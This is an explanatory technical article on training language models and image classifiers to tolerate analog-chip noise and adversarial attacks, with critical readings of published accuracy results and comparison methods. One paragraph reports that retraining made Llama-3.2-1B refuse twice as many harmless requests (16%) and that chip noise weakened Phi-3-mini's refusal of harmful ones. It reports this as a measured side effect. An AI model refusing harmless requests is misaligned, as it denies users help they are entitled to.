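In randomized smoothing, the developer adds the noise and chooses its level, but an analog chip adds noise to every calculation, even when the input is clean. A test on an ordinary digital computer gives the network's noise-free score, which shows what the trained model can do without the chip's noise. The accuracy a user gets from the device is the noisy score.

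### How an analog chip computes

A digital chip spends much of its energy moving a network's weights from memory to the processor. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by letting the memory cells do the multiplication. Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Machines*, describe the usual design:

1. The developer programs each weight into the chip as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a memory cell. A conductance can't be negative, so a pair of cells usually represents one weight.
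2. A converter turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to a row of cells.
3. The current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, which gives the product of input and weight.
4. The currents in each column add up on a shared wire, and a second converter turns the sum back into a digital number.

Analog chips could use up to a thousand times less energy than graphics processors for some large language models, according to *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025). But their results are imprecise. A cell never takes exactly the intended conductance, and this error, called programming noise, stays the same until someone reprograms the chip. Read noise changes from moment to moment, and conductances drift over months and vary with temperature. The converters add rounding errors. *ASSERT* (2026), which fits a noise model to measurements from several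 physical chips, groups all these errors into noise on the weights and noise on each layer's output.

The loss of accuracy on analog chips can be large. Zhou and colleagues cite a small network whose accuracy fell from 91.7% on digital hardware to 76.7% on an optical analog chip.

### Training with disturbed weights

Ordinary training finds weights that work well at their exact values, which an analog chip never reproduces. Zhou and colleagues measured how weight noise affects a small network that recognised 99.19% of handwritten digits without noise. They split its squared error into the variation between the outputs of noisy copies of the network and the error of those copies' average output. Both grew with the noise. A deeper version of the network lost more accuracy and a wider one lost less, probably because a wide network has more redundant paths for the same information.

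Their remedy was to add fresh Gaussian noise to every weight during training, at each forward pass, the step in which the network computes its answer. The noise level was a fixed fraction of the range between the layer's smallest and largest weights. They combined this with distillation, training the noisy network to reproduce the output probabilities of a standard network without noise. Networks trained this way tolerated up to about twice as much noise as those trained with the best earlier methods. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to transformers, the networks behind most language models, by also distilling attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another.

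### Retraining a language model for an analog chip

Büchel and colleagues at IBM applied noise training to two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The original training data are not public, so they let each model generate its own training text, 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is less than 1% of the original amount. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Round the inputs and outputs of every layer to 8 bits, as the chip's converters would.
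2. Add noise to the weights for the forward pass.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with the original model's probabilities, and calculate the correction with the noise-free weights.
4. Update the weights, then clip any that lie more than α standard deviations from zero. Values of α between 2 and 3.5 worked best.

The noisy weights in step 2 are

W + γ · max|W| · τ,

where τ is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve for each weight, and the maximum is over all weights that feed the same output. The noise level γ was 0.02 for Phi-3-mini and 0.03 for Llama. Because the noise grows with the largest weight, a network can't escape it by making all its weights larger.

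In a trial on one billion tokens of web text, Phi-3-mini averaged 67.0% with distillation and 58.9% without it. The full training took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) avoid retraining the whole model by leaving the original weights fixed on the chip and training only a small set of additional ones.

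To test the models, Büchel and colleagues simulated programming noise, using measurements from a real 64-core chip. They repeated each noisy test with ten random seeds, each corresponding to programming the chip once. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and the result on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Training | Noise-free | With chip noise | Drop |
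|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | Original | 70.03% | 62.02% | 8.01 |
| | Retrained | 68.44% | 66.22% | 2.22 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | Original | 79.91% | 58.48% | 21.43 |
| | Retrained | 76.19% | 71.35% | 4.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average | Original | 45.49% | 35.68% | 9.81 |
| | Retrained | 43.22% | 40.91% | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Original | 45.79% | 22.59% | 23.20 |
| | Retrained | 36.32% | 30.75% | 5.57 |

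Each test compares the original and retrained versions of a model, with and without noise. Retraining lowered Phi-3-mini's noise-free average by 1.59 points and raised its noisy average by 4.20, so the break-even share of noisy inputs is 1.59/5.79, or about 27%. The retrained model is clearly better on an analog chip, where noise affects every input, and the original is better on a digital computer, where noise affects none. A developer knows which hardware a model will run on and can use a different version for each, so this trade-off is easier to avoid than one caused by noisy photographs.

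Llama lost more accuracy in becoming robust on GSM8K. Its score fell by 9.5 points without noise and rose by 8.2 points with it. The gap between the two scores shrank from 23 points to less than 6, but more than half of that reduction came from the lower score without noise.

The drop also depends on how far the model scores above guessing without noise. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, noise lowered the original Llama's score by only 2 points, but its noise-free score of 26.2% was barely above the 25.2% expected from guessing, so it had almost no advantage to lose. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, its score fell from 33.2% to 26.5%. Guessing gives 25.7%, so noise removed about nine tenths of the model's advantage over guessing.

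### Differences between chips

On GSM8K, the original Phi-3-mini's score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across ten seeds, compared with 1.0 for the retrained model. Two chips programmed with the original model could easily differ by 10 points, a difference that readers can't see from the noise-free score or the noisy average. This variation probably also explains why Büchel and colleagues give the original model's noisy average as 62.02% in one comparison and 62.92% in others.

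Programming noise stays the same for every answer a chip gives, so a vote over many answers can't average it out the way randomized smoothing averages out fresh noise. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the original Phi-3-mini with one answer per problem scored 35.2% without noise and 18.3% with it. With 256 answers per problem and the best method of choosing among them, it scored 56.8% without noise and 41.4% with it. Both scores rose by more than 20 points, but the gap narrowed only from 17 points to 15.

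Changing how a model generates text may help more. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several rounds, while autoregressive models write one token after another. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found, in measurements on a hybrid cluster of 16 analog chips, that diffusion models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as autoregressive ones. The paper attributes this to diffusion models settling on words later, when more context is available, and not to noise averaging out over the rounds.

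Noise can also change behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure. Büchel and colleagues tested how often the models refuse harmful requests. Chip noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's refusal rate from 82% to 73%, although the rate varied widely between seeds, while the retrained model stayed at about 81%. But retraining doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama refused without noise, to 16%.

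### How much of the cost comes from noise

The 1.59 points that Phi-3-mini lost without noise are not the cost of noise injection alone. The retrained model's scores include 8-bit rounding, which the original's don't, and the model also went through clipping and training on generated text. A comparison after 10 billion tokens separates out the effect of the noise:

| Version of Phi-3-mini | Noise-free | With chip noise |
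|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.03% | 62.92% |
| Retrained with clipping | 68.16% | 65.44% |
| Retrained with clipping and noise | 67.97% | 65.96% |

Adding noise during training lowered the noise-free average by 0.19 points, about a tenth of the total drop, and raised the noisy average by 0.52 points. If the results vary between seeds as much as the final model's do, a difference of this size could be partly luck.

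Büchel and colleagues conclude that clipping contributes more to robustness than noise does, because the version with clipping alone gained 2.52 points over the original. This is plausible, but the comparison favours clipping. The 2.52 points include the effect of retraining, and noise was added only after clipping had already removed part of the problem. Including a version trained with noise and no clipping would make the comparison fairer.

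Clipping helps because the chip maps the largest weight to the highest conductance and scales the others in proportion. Suppose the largest weight is 1, a typical one is 0.05, and the noise is 2% of the largest, or 0.02. The noise is then 40% of a typical weight. If training limits the largest weight to 0.25, the noise falls to 0.005, or 10% of a typical weight. The measured chip noise follows a more complicated rule but affects small weights similarly, because even cells with very low conductance have some error. In Phi-3-mini, retraining raised the average signal-to-noise ratio of the weights from 12.0 to 13.7 decibels.

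Büchel and colleagues also varied the strength of the training noise. More noise narrowed the gap between the noise-free and noisy scores but lowered the noise-free score. The noisy score was highest at γ = 0.02. In their experiments, noise never improved the noise-free score, although it did for some of the image classifiers in earlier sections. More realistic noise, with an extra part proportional to each weight, brought no further benefit. The researchers infer that large weights are already robust enough and that training mainly needs to protect the small ones.

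Training on more text reduced the loss in noise-free accuracy. As retraining increased from 1 to 20 billion tokens, Phi-3-mini's average score rose from 66.7% to 68.7% without noise and from 63.7% to 66.3% with noise. Part of the apparent trade-off in shorter runs therefore came from too little training. However, Llama did slightly worse with 40 billion tokens than with 20 billion.

### Stronger noise and ageing chips

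A chip in use may be noisier than the one the researchers measured. The next table shows Phi-3-mini's average under simulated noise of other strengths, and under simulated noise from ReRAM, another type of memory. It also includes LLM-QAT, an earlier method that trains a model to work with weights rounded to 4 bits.

| Simulated noise | Original | Retrained for analog chips | LLM-QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
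| None | 70.0% | 68.7% | 65.6% |
| Measured chip noise | 62.9% | 66.3% | 60.7% |
| 1.5 times as strong | 50.1% | 63.2% | 47.3% |
| Twice as strong | 33.6% | 58.1% | 37.4% |
| ReRAM | 59.7% | 65.6% | 58.5% |

The retrained model loses 1.4 points of accuracy without noise, but it leads the original by about 3 points at the noise level measured on the chip and by more than 24 at double that level. LLM-QAT was less accurate than the original at the measured level and more accurate only when the noise was doubled. Büchel and colleagues explain that rounding always produces the same error for the same weight, so a model can adapt to that error without becoming robust to random ones.

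Retraining protects less well against ageing. In a simulation with drift and read noise, the original Phi-3-mini's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 84.6% without noise to 82.4% one minute after programming and 58.9% after a year. The retrained model fell from 84.5% to 83.4% and then 68.6%. It was almost 10 points ahead after a year, but it had lost about 15 points since the first minute. A test on a freshly programmed chip would not have shown that loss.

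### When training noise and device noise differ

Training with noise can greatly increase a network's tolerance to noise if the training noise matches the device's noise. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, added noise to the activations after every layer and recorded the midpoint noise level, where accuracy is halfway between its maximum and guessing. On CIFAR-10, training with matched noise raised this level from 0.29 to 2.59 for the small network LeNet-5, from 0.15 to 2.96 for VGG-11 and from 0.49 to 3.02 for ResNet-18. Without noise, VGG-11 was much more accurate than LeNet-5 (87.7% against 75%), but it was less robust until it was trained with noise.

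These gains overstate what a single network can do, because the researchers tested a different network at each noise level, trained at exactly that level. A real chip's noise changes with temperature and age and differs between devices. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a dissertation from the same Heidelberg group, Klein (2025) therefore stresses that training with noise worked best only when the noise was consistent between training and use.

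Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, trained LeNet-5 with activation noise of σ = 1.0 and tested it at various noise levels. Accuracy was highest at 1.0 and fell with either less or more noise. Such a network can score lower without noise than on the device, so the accuracy drop can be negative. One possible reason is that noise shifts the average output of ReLU units. Later layers adapt to this shift during training, but it disappears when the noise is removed.

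Their remedy is to vary the noise level during training. For each image, the method draws a level

σ_var from a bell curve with mean α·σ_train and standard deviation θ,

where σ_train is the noise measured on the device. It then adds Gaussian noise of level σ_var to every activation. The researchers set α to 0.45 and found that θ should be about 0.4 times σ_train. With σ_train = 1, the level is therefore usually well below 1, and exceeds it for only about one image in twelve.

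To compare methods across noise levels, Wang and colleagues use a relative area score:

rAUC = area under the method's accuracy curve / area under the best curve.

Both areas cover test noise from 0.1 to 3.0. The best curve joins the accuracies of networks trained separately for each test level, and the researchers treat it as the upper limit. They report that varied noise raises robustness from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. These percentages are ratios of areas, not accuracies. If the separately trained networks averaged 60% accuracy over the whole range, a score of 97.3% would mean an average accuracy of 58.4%, and a score of 72.3% an average of 43.4%.

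The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how much the score depends on device noise. The last column compares the two methods' accuracy at noise level σ_train.

| Device noise (σ_train) | Score, fixed noise | Score, varied noise | Change in accuracy at σ_train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% | +0.9 |
| 1.5 | 82.0% | 97.5% | 0.0 |
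| 2.1 | 83.7% | 97.0% | +1.0 |

Varied noise widened the usable range considerably at σ_train = 0.5 and above, without lowering accuracy at the expected noise level. The researchers selected θ partly to keep that accuracy unchanged, so the last column is not independent evidence that varied noise preserves it. But the same settings also improved the score on two other datasets, where accuracy at σ_train mostly held. The main exception was σ_train = 0.3, where accuracy fell in every experiment.

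The score gives every noise level from 0.1 to 3.0 the same weight. A network trained for a device with noise of 0.1 scores only 38% because it fails at levels that device may never reach. The range excludes zero, so a method could lose noise-free accuracy without affecting its score. Someone choosing a network for a particular chip would do better to weight the levels by the chip's operational profile and report noise-free accuracy separately.

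Varying the strength of the noise may still not capture every effect of temperature on a chip. *Beyond Noise* (2026) studies BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip modelled on the brain, to separate random noise from systematic errors. If heat shifts all results in one direction, noise that averages to zero imitates that shift poorly, however much the noise varies in strength.

### Noise meant to improve ordinary scores

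Some researchers add noise during training to language models that will run without noise on ordinary digital hardware. They hope this will improve the models' answers, so only the noise-free score matters. In *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They fine-tuned five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 832 simple questions and answers.

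The method first measures how strongly noise disturbs each layer, then adds noise to the activations of a few layers, usually the three most stable or the three least stable. The training loss rewards correct answers without noise, agreement between noisy and noise-free predictions, and agreement between two noisy predictions. The comparison models were fine-tuned on the same data, but without noise and with only the first of these loss terms. Any difference could therefore come from the extra loss terms as well as from the noise.

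Khadangi and colleagues report that fine-tuning with noise often matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning. For example, Qwen-0.5B's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose from 17.4% to 18.8%. Their full results are much less consistent. Across 36 noisy versions and six benchmarks, 104 of the 216 scores are higher than the score without noise, 109 are lower and 3 are equal, about what one would expect if the noise had no effect on average.

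The gains are concentrated in one model, Mistral-7B, where 68 of 120 scores improved, including 17 of 20 on the instruction-following test IFEval. For the four smaller models together, only 36 of 96 scores improved, including 3 of 16 on IFEval. Noise might help larger models more, but one model is too little evidence for that. Mistral-7B also had 20 noisy versions, and the best of 20 will usually look good by chance. Its largest gain on IFEval was 3 points, about twice the standard error for a test of 541 prompts. Some of the other gains are tiny. Llama-1B's mathematics score, for example, rose from 0.07% to 0.17%.

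The evidence on hallucinations is also weak. The researchers used 208 test questions in 17 categories, and the language model Grok 3, which had also written the training data, judged the answers. Mistral-7B improved from 93.3% to 100% on the causes of diseases and from 81.2% to 88.2% on scientific discoveries, but got worse on animals and on the subjects of paintings. The categories averaged about 12 questions each, so a few answers could account for changes of this size.

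## What a hardened model's clean accuracy should be compared with

Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison models on the same data as their noisy ones, so readers can see how much the scores changed. Papers on adversarial training often report a robust model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but not the clean accuracy of a standard model. Without that figure, a reader who learns that a robust model classifies 84% of clean images correctly can't tell whether making it robust lowered its clean accuracy by 2 points or 10.

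### The gap for 186 robust models

*VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel published in July 2026, supplies the missing references. Its 186 adversarially trained models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. On three of the four tracks, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to a limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On the fourth, the change to a CIFAR-10 image may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. For each model, Bunzel calculates

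gap = robust model's clean accuracy − reference accuracy.

A negative gap means the robust model is less accurate. Both accuracies are for undisturbed images, so the gap is not an accuracy drop. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to exact architecture only |
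|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

(Some figure captions in the paper contradict its tables. One states that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, which is impossible if the average is 87.5%.)

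On ImageNet, the same 30 robust models appear to lose either 17.9 or 8.5 points of clean accuracy, depending on the reference. They average 46.7% accuracy under attack. If a standard model scores 0% under attack, the robust models have higher overall accuracy once attackers alter enough of the inputs. That threshold is about 28% of inputs using the first reference and about 15% using the second.

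The gap between robust models and the year's best standard model can widen even when the robust models' clean accuracy stays the same. On the larger CIFAR-10 track, robust models published in 2018 averaged 87.1% clean accuracy, and those from 2019 averaged 87.0%. The best standard model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 99.4% between those years, so the gap grew from 6.4 points to 12.4. Robust models published in 2023 averaged 93.2%, but the gap was 6.3 points, almost the same as in 2018.

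The right comparison depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a model should compare the hardened model's clean accuracy with that of the best standard model it could use instead. A researcher studying how adversarial training affects clean accuracy needs a standard model with the same architecture, data and training recipe.

### Problems with the references

Bunzel took the accuracies of the best and median standard models from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and recalculated both after excluding models trained on extra data. On all three datasets, however, the best model "without extra data" has exactly the same accuracy as the best model overall. On ImageNet, that model is CoCa, with 91.0%, which the filter should have excluded because it is a large model trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Bunzel acknowledges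 that the site's label for extra data is imperfect. Since 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data, much of their 17.9-point gap could come from differences in data and model size.

The median depends on who submitted results. The ImageNet leaderboard has 105 entries with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that saw only one or a few examples of each class. The CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries each, so adding or removing one can shift the median.

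Comparing models that share an architecture should remove most of these problems, but about half of the matches are approximate. Bunzel found references for 184 of the 186 models, and 94 of those references were proxies, meaning related architectures with a published accuracy. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

At least one of these proxies seems to be wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. Bunzel gives that same figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. With the CIFAR-100 track's typical matched reference of 80.75%, the gap would be 5.6 points. The mistake probably affects other models too. The largest matched gap on the track is 34.5 points, and every robust model there has a clean accuracy of at least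 53.8%, so the reference for that gap must have been above 88%.

Exact matches avoid this error, which may be the main reason the mean CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points with exact matches alone and 17.5 with proxies included. But only 10 of the 38 models on that track have exact matches, so the two averages also describe different sets of models. On the CIFAR-10 tracks, leaving out the proxies makes the gap slightly larger.

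Even when a robust model is compared with a standard model of exactly the same architecture, their training recipes and data can differ. Bunzel collected the reference accuracies from original papers and public model libraries, and for ImageNet he deliberately used the library's original weights instead of those from a later, improved recipe. If the robust model was trained with a newer recipe, the comparison understates the accuracy lost to robustness. Extra training data for the robust model has the same effect. About a quarter of the robust models on the larger CIFAR-10 track used additional data, which can help standard models too, as it did in the self-training experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues.

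A few robust models beat their matched reference, by up to 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 this happened only when the reference was a proxy, and the best model with an exact match was 0.8 points behind its reference. It is more likely that the references were weak than that adversarial training improved accuracy. The range from exact matches, 4.0 to 14.0 points, is the best of these estimates of the typical loss, but a controlled experiment could give a somewhat different figure.

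### Parametric Noise Injection against two baselines

Whether a training method raises or lowers clean accuracy can depend entirely on the baseline. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, combined adversarial training with noise in the weights and let training choose the noise level. Each weight w in layer k becomes

w + αₖ · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. Training adjusts the factor αₖ along with the weights. In the paper's preprint, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) explain that more noise strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy on clean images.

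Ordinary training reduced every factor to below 0.01, which almost eliminated the noise. The researchers therefore used a loss that gives equal weight to clean and attacked images. Several early layers then kept much more noise, with factors of up to 0.77. The noise normally stays on during prediction. The table shows the results for a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 8/255.

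| Training of ResNet-20 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial training with learned noise | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| The same network, noise off in testing | 85.5% | 31.6% |

He et al. report that adding noise to adversarial training raises clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under attack by 6.8 points. Both gains are relative to a network trained adversarially without noise. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by 8.3 points compared with the standard network. Adding noise recovered about an eighth of that loss, which leaves clean accuracy 7.2 points below the standard network's.

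The gain of 1.1 points is also the largest among the seven networks tested. For the other six, which were deeper or wider, clean accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.3 points, and the average change over all seven was only +0.1. Accuracy under attack rose for every network, by 4.7 points on average. Overall, learned noise improved measured robustness at about the same clean accuracy.

Part of that improvement may arise because the attack uses only a single draw of the noise each time it calculates which small change would raise the loss most. With the noise off, ResNet-20's accuracy under attack was 31.6%, well below the 39.1% of the network trained without noise. He et al. argue that randomness is not the main reason for the gain, because their method stayed ahead even when the attack took 100 steps. A more convincing test would average over many draws of the noise at every step.

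### Three attempts to narrow the gap in 2026

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images close to the decision boundary, which they defined as images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack at a tenth of the usual limit. Varying the attack strength on these images during training changed clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

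The method therefore attacks images near the boundary at a tenth of the usual strength. It also makes two versions of each image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both and blends the results. A second loss term trains the network to match its prediction for this blend to the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a single network against attack limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The network receives the limit as an extra input, which a small added module uses to rescale the activations. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they trained on clean images (a limit of zero) 43% of the time instead of the 20% that equal shares would give. This raised clean accuracy from 92.1% to 93.9% and accuracy under the strongest attack from 43.5% to 45.2%. On a larger network, increasing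 the clean share to 50% raised clean accuracy by less than a point and lowered accuracy under attack by more than 4 points.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, ran one pass of adversarial training on an already trained vision transformer to find the weights with the largest gradients, meaning those that most affect the loss under attack. They then trained only the top 5% of the weights they had searched. Their main aim was to save memory, but they also expected that keeping all other weights at their original values would protect clean accuracy.

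The table compares the three methods with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at an attack limit of 8/255. Each pair lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's network used the strongest-attack setting for every image, clean or not.

| Method | Network | Standard model, clean | Ordinary adversarial training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Alignment | ResNet-18 | not reported | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
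| Many attack strengths | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 84.1% / 31.3% | 87.4% / 25.3% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | ViT-B | 96.3% | 85.0% / 41.2% | 82.6% / 41.6% |

Robust Alignment improved accuracy on clean images and under attack by about a point each, averaged over three training runs. Compared with Cons-AT, an earlier method that also rewards consistent predictions, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Wang, Ye and colleagues did not include a standard model. Hou and Liu measured 95.1% clean accuracy for one with the same architecture, which would leave a gap of about 11 points, though the two papers used different training recipes.

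Hou and Liu also report a clean accuracy of 93.9%, only 1.2 points below the standard model. The network reaches this accuracy when it is given the information that an image is clean, much like the rule in the earlier two-feature example that was given each input's noise level. In practice, a defender usually doesn't know whether an image has been attacked. If the network is always set for clean images, its accuracy under a 20-step attack at the highest limit is 11.7%. If it is always set for the strongest attack, its clean accuracy is 87.4%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs to be given the attack strength and leave estimating it to future work.

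The choice of attack also changes the ranking. Under the 20-step attack, Hou and Liu's network scored 45.2% and the ordinary adversarially trained network scored 43.1%. Under AutoAttack, Hou and Liu's network was 6 points behind, and the gap grew to 13 points with a larger network. These results contradict the paper's claim that the method matches or beats the best ordinary network at every strength under every attack tested. With its setting fixed at the strongest attack, the network has 3.4 points more clean accuracy than the ordinary one but 6.0 points less accuracy under AutoAttack, so it has moved along the trade-off curve.

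The two ResNet-18 baselines scored 46.7% and 31.3% under AutoAttack, even though both papers used ordinary adversarial training with the same dataset and attack limit. The papers differ in the length of training and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and they may also have chosen their final networks differently. A new method could beat the weaker baseline by 10 points and still be worse than the stronger one.

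Sparse fine-tuning had a clean accuracy 2.5 points lower than adversarial training of all weights and 13.7 points lower than the standard model. Wang, Ding and Wang emphasise the comparison with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Sparse fine-tuning was 3 points more accurate on clean images than LoRA, which reached 79.5%. With the TRADES loss function, sparse fine-tuning also had higher clean accuracy than full training (87.0% against 86.2%), but full training was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack. The researchers state that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

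### When a difference in clean accuracy is credible

To measure the effect of a training method, researchers need to train the standard model themselves, with the same architecture and data. The amount of training should also match, whether measured in passes through the data or in computation. These measures differ because an attack with ten steps needs about ten extra gradient calculations for each training step, so after the same number of passes, the robust model has used roughly eleven times as much computation. If the standard model stops training too early, the comparison can hide a real loss in clean accuracy. In the noise sweep by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, doubling the number of passes raised the standard network's clean accuracy by 1.3 points, more than the gains reported for many methods.

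The next source of doubt is the limited number of test images. For a model with accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 94% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.24 points. If two such models were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.34 points, so a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance.

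Researchers usually test both models on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. If the test set happens to contain many hard images, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes, because only images that exactly one model gets right affect it. The standard error of the difference follows from the earlier formula for the accuracy drop, with b now the share of images that only the first model gets right and g the share that only the second gets right.

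Suppose a standard model scores 94.0% on 10,000 test images and a robust one scores 93.5%. Only the standard model is right on 200 of the images, and only the robust one is right on 150. Comparing the models image by image gives a standard error of 0.19 points for the difference, whereas treating the two accuracies as independent gives 0.34. The half-point difference is therefore 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.5.

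The same result follows from treating the 350 disagreements as coin tosses, which is the idea behind McNemar's test. If the models were equally accurate, each would be right on about 175 of them, and a split as uneven as 200 to 150 would occur less than 1% of the time. But if the models made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 1,170 images, and pairing would not help. Readers can check which case applies only if researchers release the result for each image.

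Pairing removes much of the variation due to the choice of test images, but none of the variation between training runs. In the CIFAR-10 results of Wang, Ye and colleagues, clean accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between runs. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points from this variation alone. With ten runs, the standard error falls to 0.11 points.

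Repeating only the test doesn't measure variation between training runs. He and colleagues give a spread over five trials, but none for the clean accuracy of networks without noise. The trials therefore seem to repeat only the test, with new noise and new attacks.

Choosing settings such as the noise level or the weight on clean images requires a separate validation set, because choosing them by test accuracy favours lucky results. If ten settings are equally good and luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of the ten will score about 0.3 points too high on average. The same applies to choosing which stage of a training run to report. Wang, Ye and colleagues report each run at the point where accuracy under a 10-step attack was highest, and if they measured this on test images, their adversarial accuracies are slightly too high. The standard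 model needs as many attempts as the hardened one, because a researcher who tries ten settings for a new method and only one for the standard model will tend to find a gain even where none exists.
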